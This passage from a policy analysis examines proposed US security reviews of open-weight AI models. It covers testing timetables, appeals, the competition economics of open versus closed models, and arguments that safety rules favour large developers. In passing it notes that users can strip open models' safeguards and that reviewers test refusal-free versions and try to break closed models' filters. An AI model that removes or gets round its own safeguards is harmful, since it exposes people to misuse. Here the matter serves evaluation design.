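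The United States could also share the work with Britain, since CAISI and AISI have already tested Kimi K3 together. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The White House had dropped this request by October 11, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If both countries tested a model in parallel, the developer could get two opinions without the longer wait that consecutive reviews would cause.

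The administration has moved control of CAISI closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Some observers told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that this could bring the agency more money and influence. Critics fear that officials will soften the agency's findings to suit the industry. Published deadlines and reasons would make such interference easier to detect.

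### Confidentiality and appeal

A developer that submits an unreleased model risks a leak. For a closed model, stolen weights could destroy much of the product's value. An open-weight developer plans to give the weights away, so a leak would mainly take away its control over the launch date. The public could be harmed more, because a leak during the review would give criminals the model before anyone had decided whether it was safe. The June order calls for protection against hackers, dishonest insiders and misuse of intellectual property, but leaves the details to the framework.

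The government's good reasons for keeping its test questions secret don't justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this distinction to Mitchell, saying there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could publish the filing requirements, the deadlines and the name of the deciding official without revealing the questions.

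Developers currently have little chance to appeal. The June order gives them no right they could enforce in court, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that officials need to share test results only "as appropriate". A developer may not know its score or how its model was tested, which would make the result hard to dispute.

In 2012, after a review by CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States for security risks, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have been able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A model reviewer could similarly give the developer a short unclassified summary of the evidence and a chance to respond. Appeals should go to an official who took no part in the first decision, because a court case would usually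 last longer than the review.

### Models published abroad

If a developer won't submit a model, the government can still test it after publication. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, which was 22 days after Z.ai released it. It published its report on GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out. These reviews were too late to affect the releases, but they gave defenders an independent measure of the new threat. They also give reviewers a baseline to compare the next American model against.

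Officials can start reviewing a model before its weights are released if the foreign developer launches a hosted service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If they start on launch day, they could have early results when the weights are released, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. They would still need to test the downloaded weights without safeguards. They could publish a short warning first and the full report later.

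### A timetable for one open-weight model

Suppose an American developer plans to publish a model with a trillion parameters and has already done the slow work, including any specialised training and the tests in which the model does not refuse requests. The proposed timetable below is in calendar days. It would fit within the 30 days that the June order allows for access, and any appeal would come afterwards.

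| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files its evidence, the final weights, and the versions it trained to comply or to be more capable |
| 2 | The reviewer accepts the file or lists what is missing; if it does neither, the file counts as complete |
| 3–9 | The reviewer runs private cyber and biology tests on the version without refusals and compares it with the best public open-weight model |
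| 10 | The reviewer clears the model or gives reasons for a second phase; silence clears a model that trails on every dangerous ability |
| 11–25 | Specialists test the more capable versions, while trusted partners use the model to find and fix flaws |
| 25 | The developer receives an unclassified summary of the findings |
| 28 | The developer replies |
| 30 | The reviewer advises the developer to publish, to wait until a stated date, or to offer the model only as a hosted service |
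| 35 | A separate official answers any appeal |

No government has shown that it can complete the first phase in ten days. CAISI took 22 days to evaluate GLM-5.2, but that evaluation was much wider than the first phase, and CAISI had no evidence file from the developer to start from. The second phase is about as long as that evaluation.

Some developers could fit the first phase into their existing plans. If Mistral had finished training Large 4 and filed by October 19, ten days before it published the weights, the review would not have delayed the release. Ergo would probably have passed in the first phase too. A model like GLM-5.3 would have gone into the second phase, and trusted partners would have had about two weeks with it before the reviewer gave its advice.

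The reviewer should end the second phase early if another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because further delay would hold back only the developer that agreed to the review.

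## What open models do for competition

Even a ten-day review does some harm if it keeps a cheaper model from buyers. The amount of harm depends on how much open-weight models hold down AI prices, which varies between the sale of models, hosting, applications and chips. A free model can ruin one of these businesses while bringing customers to another.

### Defining the market

Competition authorities define a market by asking what buyers would switch to if a price rose. They often imagine that one company owns every product in the proposed market and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. Suppose closed coding models sell for $10 a task and cost $6 a task to run. A 5% rise lifts the profit on each task from $4.00 to $4.50, so the company gains unless it loses more than 11% of its sales (1 − 4.00 ÷ 4.50). If more than 11% of sales would move to open-weight models, open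 and closed models belong in one market.

How closely open models compete with closed ones probably depends on the task. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied the use of models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. In late 2025, OpenRouter's users chose much more capable models for programming than for translation, for which they paid an average of only $0.17 per million input tokens. An open model can therefore compete closely with closed ones in translation but only weakly in difficult programming. A hospital that must keep records on its own computers may not consider a closed service a substitute at all.

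| Business | Examples of competitors | What an open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI | Adds a rival that buyers can get for little more than the cost of running it |
| Hosting | Amazon, Together AI, Groq | Lets many companies sell access to the same model |
| Applications | Makers of coding tools and customer-service software | Removes the cost of training a model and the dependence on one supplier |
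| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon | Increases sales if cheaper models lead people to use more AI |

### How an open release puts pressure on prices

Buyers will pay more for a closed model than for an open one only if it offers advantages such as better answers, reliable service or avoiding the trouble of switching. If an open model costs $2 a task and these advantages are worth $3 to the buyer, the closed developer can charge at most $5. That maximum falls when open models improve, because the closed model's advantages are then worth less, and when competition between hosts lowers the open model's price.

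*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found 16 companies selling access to the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new companies began serving open models.

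Competition among hosts is strongest for popular models. In late 2025, 137 open models on OpenRouter had a single host and only 14 had ten or more. Licences can also limit competition. Under Ergo's licence, the large cloud companies best placed to undercut Amazon's hosting need Amazon's agreement before they can host it.

Open models benefit application companies, which can skip training their own. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that the computing to train a model cost $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both now old models. A start-up can fine-tune a free model instead. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face built from Alibaba's Qwen family.

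A company that uses an open model can also change hosts without changing the model, so it keeps its instructions, tests and fine-tuning. Moving from a closed model to an open one takes more work. According to Taboga, a company may have to rebuild things such as chat histories, connections to other software and tests tuned to one model's behavior. Even so, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

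### Price gaps at similar quality

Nagle and Yue found that between May and September 2025, OpenRouter's users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87% less. The open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. Part of the price gap could reflect quality, so Demirer and colleagues compared models with equal scores on Artificial Analysis's index. In their statistical model, being open lowers the natural logarithm of the price by about 2, which makes an open model's price e⁻², or 13.5%, of a closed one's, again about 87% less.

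The largest open models of 2026 are not nearly as cheap. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used about twice as many output tokens as the median model, so Taboga compares the cost of running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests. This was $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with Sol, which made K3 only 29% cheaper.

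Neither 2025 study shows how much closed models would have cost without open ones. Developers rarely change a closed model's price after release. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of the weekly observations that Demirer and colleagues collected, and open models in 10.5%. Competition is more likely to affect the price of the next model. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 per million tokens for Opus 4.8 but charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, though that cut could be a response to either cheaper closed models or open ones.

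Demirer and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of price by comparing hosts of the same model from day to day. The model's quality is the same at every host, so it can't explain why one host gains customers after cutting its price. They estimate that a 10% price cut raises a host's sales by slightly more than 10%, but acknowledge that hosts may change prices in response to demand, which would distort the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, buyers don't treat hosts as interchangeable, since a small cut would win almost all the business if they did. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell hosting.

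### Amazon's test of Ergo

Amazon more recently compared its open-weight model, Ergo, with a closed one, Claude Opus 5.5, on private software tasks. Ergo scored 65.4% and Opus 85.3%, but Ergo cost $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus, according to Amazon's figures in The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

The Rundown AI points out that buyers should count retries and human review as well. If F is the cost of noticing and repairing a failed task, the average cost of each task is:

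Ergo: $1.41 + 0.346 × F

Opus 5.5: $14.10 + 0.147 × F

The two cost the same when F is about $64. Ergo is cheaper for work that software can check automatically, but Opus may be cheaper if each failure takes a programmer an hour to find and fix.

A company with good automatic tests could also use both models. If it tried Ergo first and sent only the failures to Opus, it would spend $1.41 + (0.346 × $14.10), or about $6.30 a task. That is less than half the cost of using Opus for everything, although the tasks Ergo fails are probably harder and might cost more than average on Opus. The open model would do most of the work, but the company would still need the closed one for the rest.

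There is little evidence yet on Ergo's costs from outside Amazon. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the programmer Adam Bien reports processing one podcast transcript with both Ergo and Opus. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and produced 20 verified links, while Opus cost $1.04 and produced 32. Opus cost three to five times as much as Ergo in this one trial, a smaller difference than Amazon's tenfold figure.

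### Adoption and savings

Open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic moved up and down in 2025. By Demirer and colleagues' count, it rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. Their share rose sharply in 2026. Taboga estimated the weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in trillions of tokens:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from the four US developers | Their share |
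|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers lost share even though their traffic grew almost fortyfold in 18 months. The remaining 77% includes closed models from other companies, but the investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open share at 69.1% in a 2026 snapshot.

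OpenRouter isn't typical of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled about 1% of sales in 2025, and its users are developers who have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open models' share of tokens also overstates their commercial importance. In 2025 they accounted for about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter but only 4% of the revenue.

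Large companies are also adopting open models, at least for some work. American Action Forum reports that open models account for about 25% of AI use at the telephone company AT&T, which expects the figure to reach 80%. AT&T's stated reasons include lower cost and control of its data. Some of these models are Chinese, which raises separate questions about dependence.

The most quoted estimate of what users would have saved in 2025 by switching to open models is Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion. They identified, week by week, closed models that cost more and scored lower than some open model, and calculated the savings from switching. These came to 70.6% of spending on OpenRouter. Applying that share to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion gives the $24.8 billion.

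That is how much buyers could have saved if they cared only about price and test scores. Nagle and Yue don't assume that real buyers do. They found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores, and suggest that trust, switching costs or lack of information may explain the difference. They call these comparisons descriptive and don't claim that openness itself causes the lower use. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

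Nagle and Yue's figure for the savings buyers actually made is much smaller, at $350 million to $1.23 billion. They calculated it by assuming that open models vanished and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, with closed prices unchanged. If closed developers would have charged more without open rivals, the true benefit is larger, but nobody has measured that additional benefit.

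### Competition authorities' views

US officials of both parties have said that open models help competition. In July 2024, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator* that open-weight models could lower costs and barriers to entry for start-ups. She added that this would happen only under certain conditions, since building a foundation model takes a lot of capital. According to Jung in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC’s August Open Commission Meeting*, FTC technology staff published a similar view that summer and also described risks.

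Gail Slater, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Trump, took much the same position in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) quotes her saying that a truly open model can promote competition "if done correctly". Her condition matters for licences like Ergo's, which restrict who may host the model.

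The FTC's emphasis has since moved to the resources developers need to train models. Andrew Ferguson, its current chairman, said in August 2026 that competition among language model developers was "pretty ferocious". He saw the greatest antitrust risks in chips, power and construction, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports. Before he became chairman, he warned the FTC not to rush into regulating AI but to remain watchful, according to the law firm White & Case's *Eyes on AI*.

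The European Commission, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the FTC and the Justice Department committed in July 2024 to working for "fair, open, and competitive markets" in AI (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024, *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*).

### The industry's case for open weights

On July 24, 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a group of companies led by Microsoft published an open letter against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which joined late. The signatories argue in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that:

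1. Open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own.
2. More companies can therefore compete in models, cloud services, chips and applications.
3. This competition lowers prices and prevents customers from becoming tied to one supplier.
4. Governments should therefore avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

The evidence on hosting and prices at least partly supports the first three points. The fourth depends on the type of restriction, since a ban would remove the benefits while a short review would delay them. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but accept that unlawful copying of closed models needs targeted legal remedies.

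Most signatories have something to gain from open models:

| Signatories | Commercial interest |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | They sell processors to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | They rent out computing power |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Hugging Face | They host or distribute open models |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | They develop open models |
| Uber, DoorDash, Spotify | They buy AI and want it cheaper |
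| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | They invest in start-ups that can build on free models |

Some of these companies also profit from closed models. Google sells its own, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They would earn money whether customers chose open or closed models, so their support for open weights is less self-serving than that of a company that only hosts open models.

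Anthropic, whose closed models compete with open ones, didn't sign. In a company statement three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for action against industrial-scale distillation and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, asked US lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models. The group argued that these models benefit industries across the economy, partly by lowering AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies build AI into their products, so a cheaper model raises their profits or lets them cut prices.

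### Who profits from a free model

Amazon gives away Ergo but sells the computing to run it, and Nvidia gains from almost any popular model. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while use of both open and closed models grew.

Taboga concludes that open models mostly move profits from one part of the industry to another. Customers buy a working service, which needs software, computing power, support and someone to hold responsible as well as a model. For example, Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it announced K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

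Buyers still gain if profits move to a business with many competitors, such as hosting, but less so if they move to chips, where Nvidia is the main supplier. A competition authority that looked only at falling model prices could miss rising market power in chips, which is a reason to take Ferguson's concern seriously.

The companies most exposed to a new open model may be other developers of open models. Between July 15 and 17, 2026, as Moonshot announced K3, shares in Z.ai fell 35.1% and those in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17.1%. Nvidia fell 4.6%. Taboga doesn't attribute these falls to K3 alone, because companies were reporting earnings and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating at the same time. But the pattern suggests investors expected K3 to take business from developers that had little else to sell.

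### Whether the releases will continue

Developers can stop releasing open models whenever it no longer suits them. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They use a structural model, fitted to developers' actual choices, which assumes that developers weigh present and future gains when deciding how open to be. The model's causal conclusions depend on that assumption. If it holds, companies release open models mainly for long-term goals, such as attracting application developers, and could stop once they have achieved them.

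Models already published would remain available, but they wouldn't keep prices down for long. Demirer and colleagues report that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February of that year. An open model that nobody improves can therefore lose most of its customers in less than a year.

Open weights also do little to make training cheaper. Meta expected to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. In 2024, NTIA's *Competition Innovation Research* described the effect of open weights on industry concentration as uncertain. On OpenRouter, the number of companies developing closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025. The number developing open models reached 75, but some of them only modified other companies' models.

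The computer scientist Yoav Artzi asks in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* who will pay for future open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but they can't donate thousands of processors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) is more hopeful because companies built profitable businesses on the free systems Linux and Android. It acknowledges that investors have so far put much less money into open developers than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

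### Investment at the frontier

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now leads strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that open models threaten the investment behind new abilities. In a post about K3 that Solmaz reproduces, he calls them "inherently decelerationist" and says that they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument is:

1. Developers pay for frontier training because they expect to charge high prices for new abilities.
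2. An open model that soon matches those abilities forces the prices down.
3. Investors then expect lower returns and spend less on the next model.
4. If open models come to dominate, the state will end up providing AI as a public good, which Ball calls "full AI communism".

Ball's employer sells closed models, although Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes him as personally supportive of open ones.

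Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that private companies often supply free goods and still invest. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, and companies built Android and much of cloud computing on it while the profits moved to other products. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position, arguing that customers who value frontier models will keep paying for them despite free substitutes, and that if they switch, the extra ability wasn't worth its price.

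That answers the fourth step better than the third. Customers may value a new ability highly but still refuse to pay much for it once a free copy exists, and then nobody has a reason to fund the original. Whether this happens depends on the capability lag. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until an open model matches it, then $100 million a month for the rest of its first year. With a four-month lag, it earns $4.8 billion that year; with a two-month lag, it earns $3 billion and only breaks even.

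So far investment doesn't appear to have fallen. The use of closed models and Nvidia's sales both grew after DeepSeek R1, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of K3. These facts don't rule out Ball's claim, because investment might have grown faster without open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points in the 15 days after closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones, which may mean that investors distinguish between the two. But some of the 15-day periods overlap, and bond yields don't measure spending on AI.

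Ball's argument is strongest if open developers depend on distilling closed models, because they would then be using abilities that others paid to create. Stout thinks closed developers should deal with this by policing their own services. Taboga doubts that copying works well for long tasks. A copy that departs from the original's behaviour in 1% of steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and it may not have learned how to recover.

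### Free models and predatory pricing

A closed developer that loses business to a free model might accuse its rival of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors. In the United States, it would usually have to show that the rival could later recover its losses by raising prices. Stout considers this very hard to show for open weights, since a developer like Moonshot can't raise the price of a model that anyone can already download.

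To recover its losses from giving a model away, Moonshot could keep its next model closed and charge more for it. This would work only if competitors such as Z.ai, Amazon and Mistral had left the market by then. It would also be difficult to show that Moonshot had priced the free model below cost, because each additional download costs the company almost nothing. A price of zero is clearly below cost only if the court counts training costs. EU law on predatory pricing doesn't require proof that a company could recover its losses, but it applies only to dominant companies, and Moonshot isn't one.

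Stout thinks complaints about state-backed Chinese models belong under trade law as dumping claims, for which the government would need evidence of underpricing and of harm to American companies. A claim against Amazon would face a different problem, because Amazon can earn back the cost of Ergo by selling hosting at a profit today, without driving anyone out of the market.

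## How security rules can favour some developers over others

Predatory pricing hurts competitors by lowering the price they can charge. A company can also hurt them by raising their costs, a strategy that Salop and Scheffman (1983) made well known in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Hviid and Olczak explain in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that this strategy has two advantages over predation: the company can profit at once, and its rivals don't have to leave the market for it to work.

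A security rule can favour large developers and drive out small ones even if nobody intended it to. A large developer may gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. This can happen even when regulators are honest, so it is a separate problem from regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they regulate instead of the public.

Higher costs for a competitor don't always harm customers. In an article published by the Cato Institute, Krattenmaker and Salop would first ask whether companies' conduct unavoidably and significantly raises their competitors' costs and, if so, whether this lets those companies charge more than a competitive price. A security review that put one small open-weight developer out of business would probably not raise prices, because dozens of others would remain, but a review that stopped Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot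 from publishing their models might.

### Fixed costs

Most of the cost of a review doesn't depend on how much the developer spent on training or how many customers it has. As an illustration, suppose a review costs $2 million. One developer has a training budget of $50 million and another has $5 billion:

$2 million ÷ $50 million = 4%

$2 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.04%

The burden on the smaller developer is 100 times as heavy. A one-off cost like this doesn't make each answer more expensive to produce, so a developer that has paid it has little reason to raise prices. The greater danger is that a developer won't publish its model at all, especially if it earns nothing from downloads.

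The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the Act. The non-profit assumed that five extra staff would spend three months testing a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and longer on bigger models. It added the cost of an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
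|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called compliance costs negligible and recommended stricter rules. But it assumed that every developer had a payroll of about €41 million a year, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. That payroll equals two-thirds of the investment in the smallest model. If that model's developer had a payroll of €5 million instead, compliance would take about 3.4% of its investment. The estimate also leaves out the specialised model training that a worst-case test requires, for which OpenAI assumed at least $1 million of computing.

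Rules that require only reporting cost developers less. The US Commerce Department estimated that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) notes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that trade groups called this estimate far too low, and that small companies often have to hire outsiders. California's official estimate for a privacy risk assessment was 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. At the $148 an hour that cybersecurity consultants charge, the same work costs $17,760. A small developer that hires consultants can therefore pay more than a large one for the same compliance work, both in total and relative to its size.

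Companies that build products on a model may have their own compliance costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act at about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards for one "high-risk" system, a legal category for uses such as hiring. A start-up that saved millions by fine-tuning a free model would still have to pay this.

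### Delay

A mandatory wait hurts a developer most when competitors are close behind. For example, a developer might expect a 90-day lead before a competitor matches its model. If it must wait 30 days while the competitor keeps to its schedule, it loses a third of that lead (30 ÷ 90). A developer with a one-year lead would lose about 8% of it to the same wait.

If one developer is ready to release a model 90 days before its rival and both must wait 30 days, it keeps its 90-day lead, and customers get both models a month late. A delay therefore changes developers' relative positions mainly when some of them are exempt or outside the regulator's jurisdiction. It can also hurt a start-up with no other product, which has to pay its staff while it waits.

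The first company to offer a new kind of product may wait longest for approval. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first maker of a new type of high-risk medical device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in US approval than those who followed. Stern estimated the cost of such a delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so scientific difficulty doesn't explain most of the difference. The developer of the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability could face a similar delay if officials have to work out their standards while it waits for a decision.

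### Duties that assume control after release

An open-weight developer can't monitor users, suspend accounts or recall copies. A law that required every developer to do these things would in effect ban open weights, while closed developers would comply by doing what they already do.

California avoided favouring some developers over others when it drafted SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, large open-weight developers must publish a safety policy and report critical incidents like other large developers, but the incident duties are flexible enough for them to meet.

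A neutral safety test can still have unequal results. If an open and a closed model are equally good at writing exploits, the closed model may pass because its filters block most malicious requests, while the open one fails because users can remove its safeguards. The difference is fair to the extent that the filters work, so a reviewer should try to break the closed model's safeguards as well, since AISI's experts did so with GPT-5.5.

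### Uncertain liability

No court has decided whether a developer is negligent if it publishes a frontier model that later enables a large attack, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). A developer that can't estimate its liability may keep the weights private. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposed a safe harbour, which would protect developers that met certain conditions.

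Unlike a fixed cost, this uncertainty may deter large companies more than small ones. If a release carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion claim, a company that can pay in full has an expected loss of $10 million. A start-up with $50 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $500,000. The start-up may still have trouble finding investors or insurance. But the companies that can afford to train the best open models, such as Amazon and Meta, also have the most to lose in court.

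### Evidence from data protection law

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law limits how companies use personal data, and companies that break it can be fined up to 4% of global revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the law's effect on companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing each time as a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

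| Measure | One week after enforcement | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Links between websites and all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Links between websites and advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

When websites cut back on suppliers, they were more likely to keep the largest ones, especially Google and Facebook, so concentration rose. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share.

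The first-week figures are more reliable than the later ones, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what would have happened by December without the law. The recovery may also reflect weak enforcement, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The team didn't observe prices, so its results don't establish that customers paid more.

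The study does suggest that AI rules could help large developers by influencing customers' choices, regardless of the developers' own costs. Johnson and colleagues think websites may have preferred large suppliers because they seemed more likely to comply with the law. If a hospital were responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, it might likewise choose OpenAI over a start-up that had fine-tuned an open model. It is harder to estimate the size of this effect from the study, because the GDPR applied to almost any business that handled Europeans' data, whereas a review of leading models would cover a few dozen releases a year.

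### Evidence from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence and full approval before sale. Class II devices go through a lighter review, and most Class I devices need only a registered factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of completing the FDA process was $75 million for Class III devices and $24 million for Class II.

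*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it did not move, before and after the change. In the 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, the number of companies submitting their first device rose from a low base of 0.1 per type per year to about 0.7, an increase of 600%.

Companies with the least experience of FDA approval gained most. Their submissions of new devices rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced companies. This is good evidence that knowing how to get through a review is an advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have had government testers examine several models, so they would have a similar advantage over a developer submitting its first model.

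More competition didn't always lower prices. Rogers found no clear change in the price of medical procedures after moves from Class III to Class II, but a 32% fall after moves from Class II to Class I.

The results on safety are mixed. There was no clear change in serious injuries and deaths after moves from Class III to Class II, though hospitalisations may have risen. After moves to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes this fall to liability, arguing that manufacturers had to take more care once they lost the legal protection that came with FDA clearance. Safety improved less at small companies, which can escape large claims through bankruptcy.

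These findings are a weak argument for leaving new AI models unreviewed. Rogers studied established devices whose faults were well understood, and estimated that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II improved safety only once it had been in use for about 30 years. Liability is also likely to work less well for open-weight models, because a patient usually knows which implant failed, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. However, the reviews in his study cost tens of millions of dollars and took many months, so a ten-day check would deter far fewer companies.

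### The argument that safety rules are a moat

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*. Critics of this kind say that large developers want a moat, meaning a lasting barrier against competitors. Their argument is roughly:

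1. Safety rules cost start-ups and open-weight developers more, relative to their size, than they cost large closed developers.
2. Some of the smaller competitors will therefore give up.
3. The large closed developers will then be able to charge more.
4. They campaign for safety rules for this reason.
5. Governments should therefore reject the rules.

The usual reply to the first premise is to set thresholds that exempt smaller developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and neither law is aimed at small developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that many of the rules his company has backed exempt developers with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. Mishcon de Reya considers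 this the right structure but thinks AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

Thresholds protect small developers from the direct cost of complying with a rule, but not from the rule's effects on the large companies whose free models they build on. If Amazon stopped publishing weights because of a rule, a start-up that builds on Amazon's models would lose its supplier, even though the rule didn't apply to the start-up.

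Amodei also disputes the third premise. He accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blames computing costs rather than regulation, as Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. His explanation fits the development of frontier models, since a $2 million review makes little difference to a company that must first raise $5 billion. It fits hosting and applications less well, because open weights let companies compete there without paying for training.

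Not all large developers support the rules. When California debated SB 53, Anthropic backed it and industry groups opposed it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed the open letter against restricting open weights, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory to refuse (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). If such restrictions were a reliable way to make money, Google and OpenAI should have wanted them too. But signing a letter takes little effort, and both companies signed only after their absence had become news (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026).

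Even if the fourth premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. GLM-5.3 can build working exploits whether or not Anthropic profits from people's worry about it. A company's motive is a good reason to have someone else check its evidence and write the thresholds, but it doesn't justify rejecting the rules.

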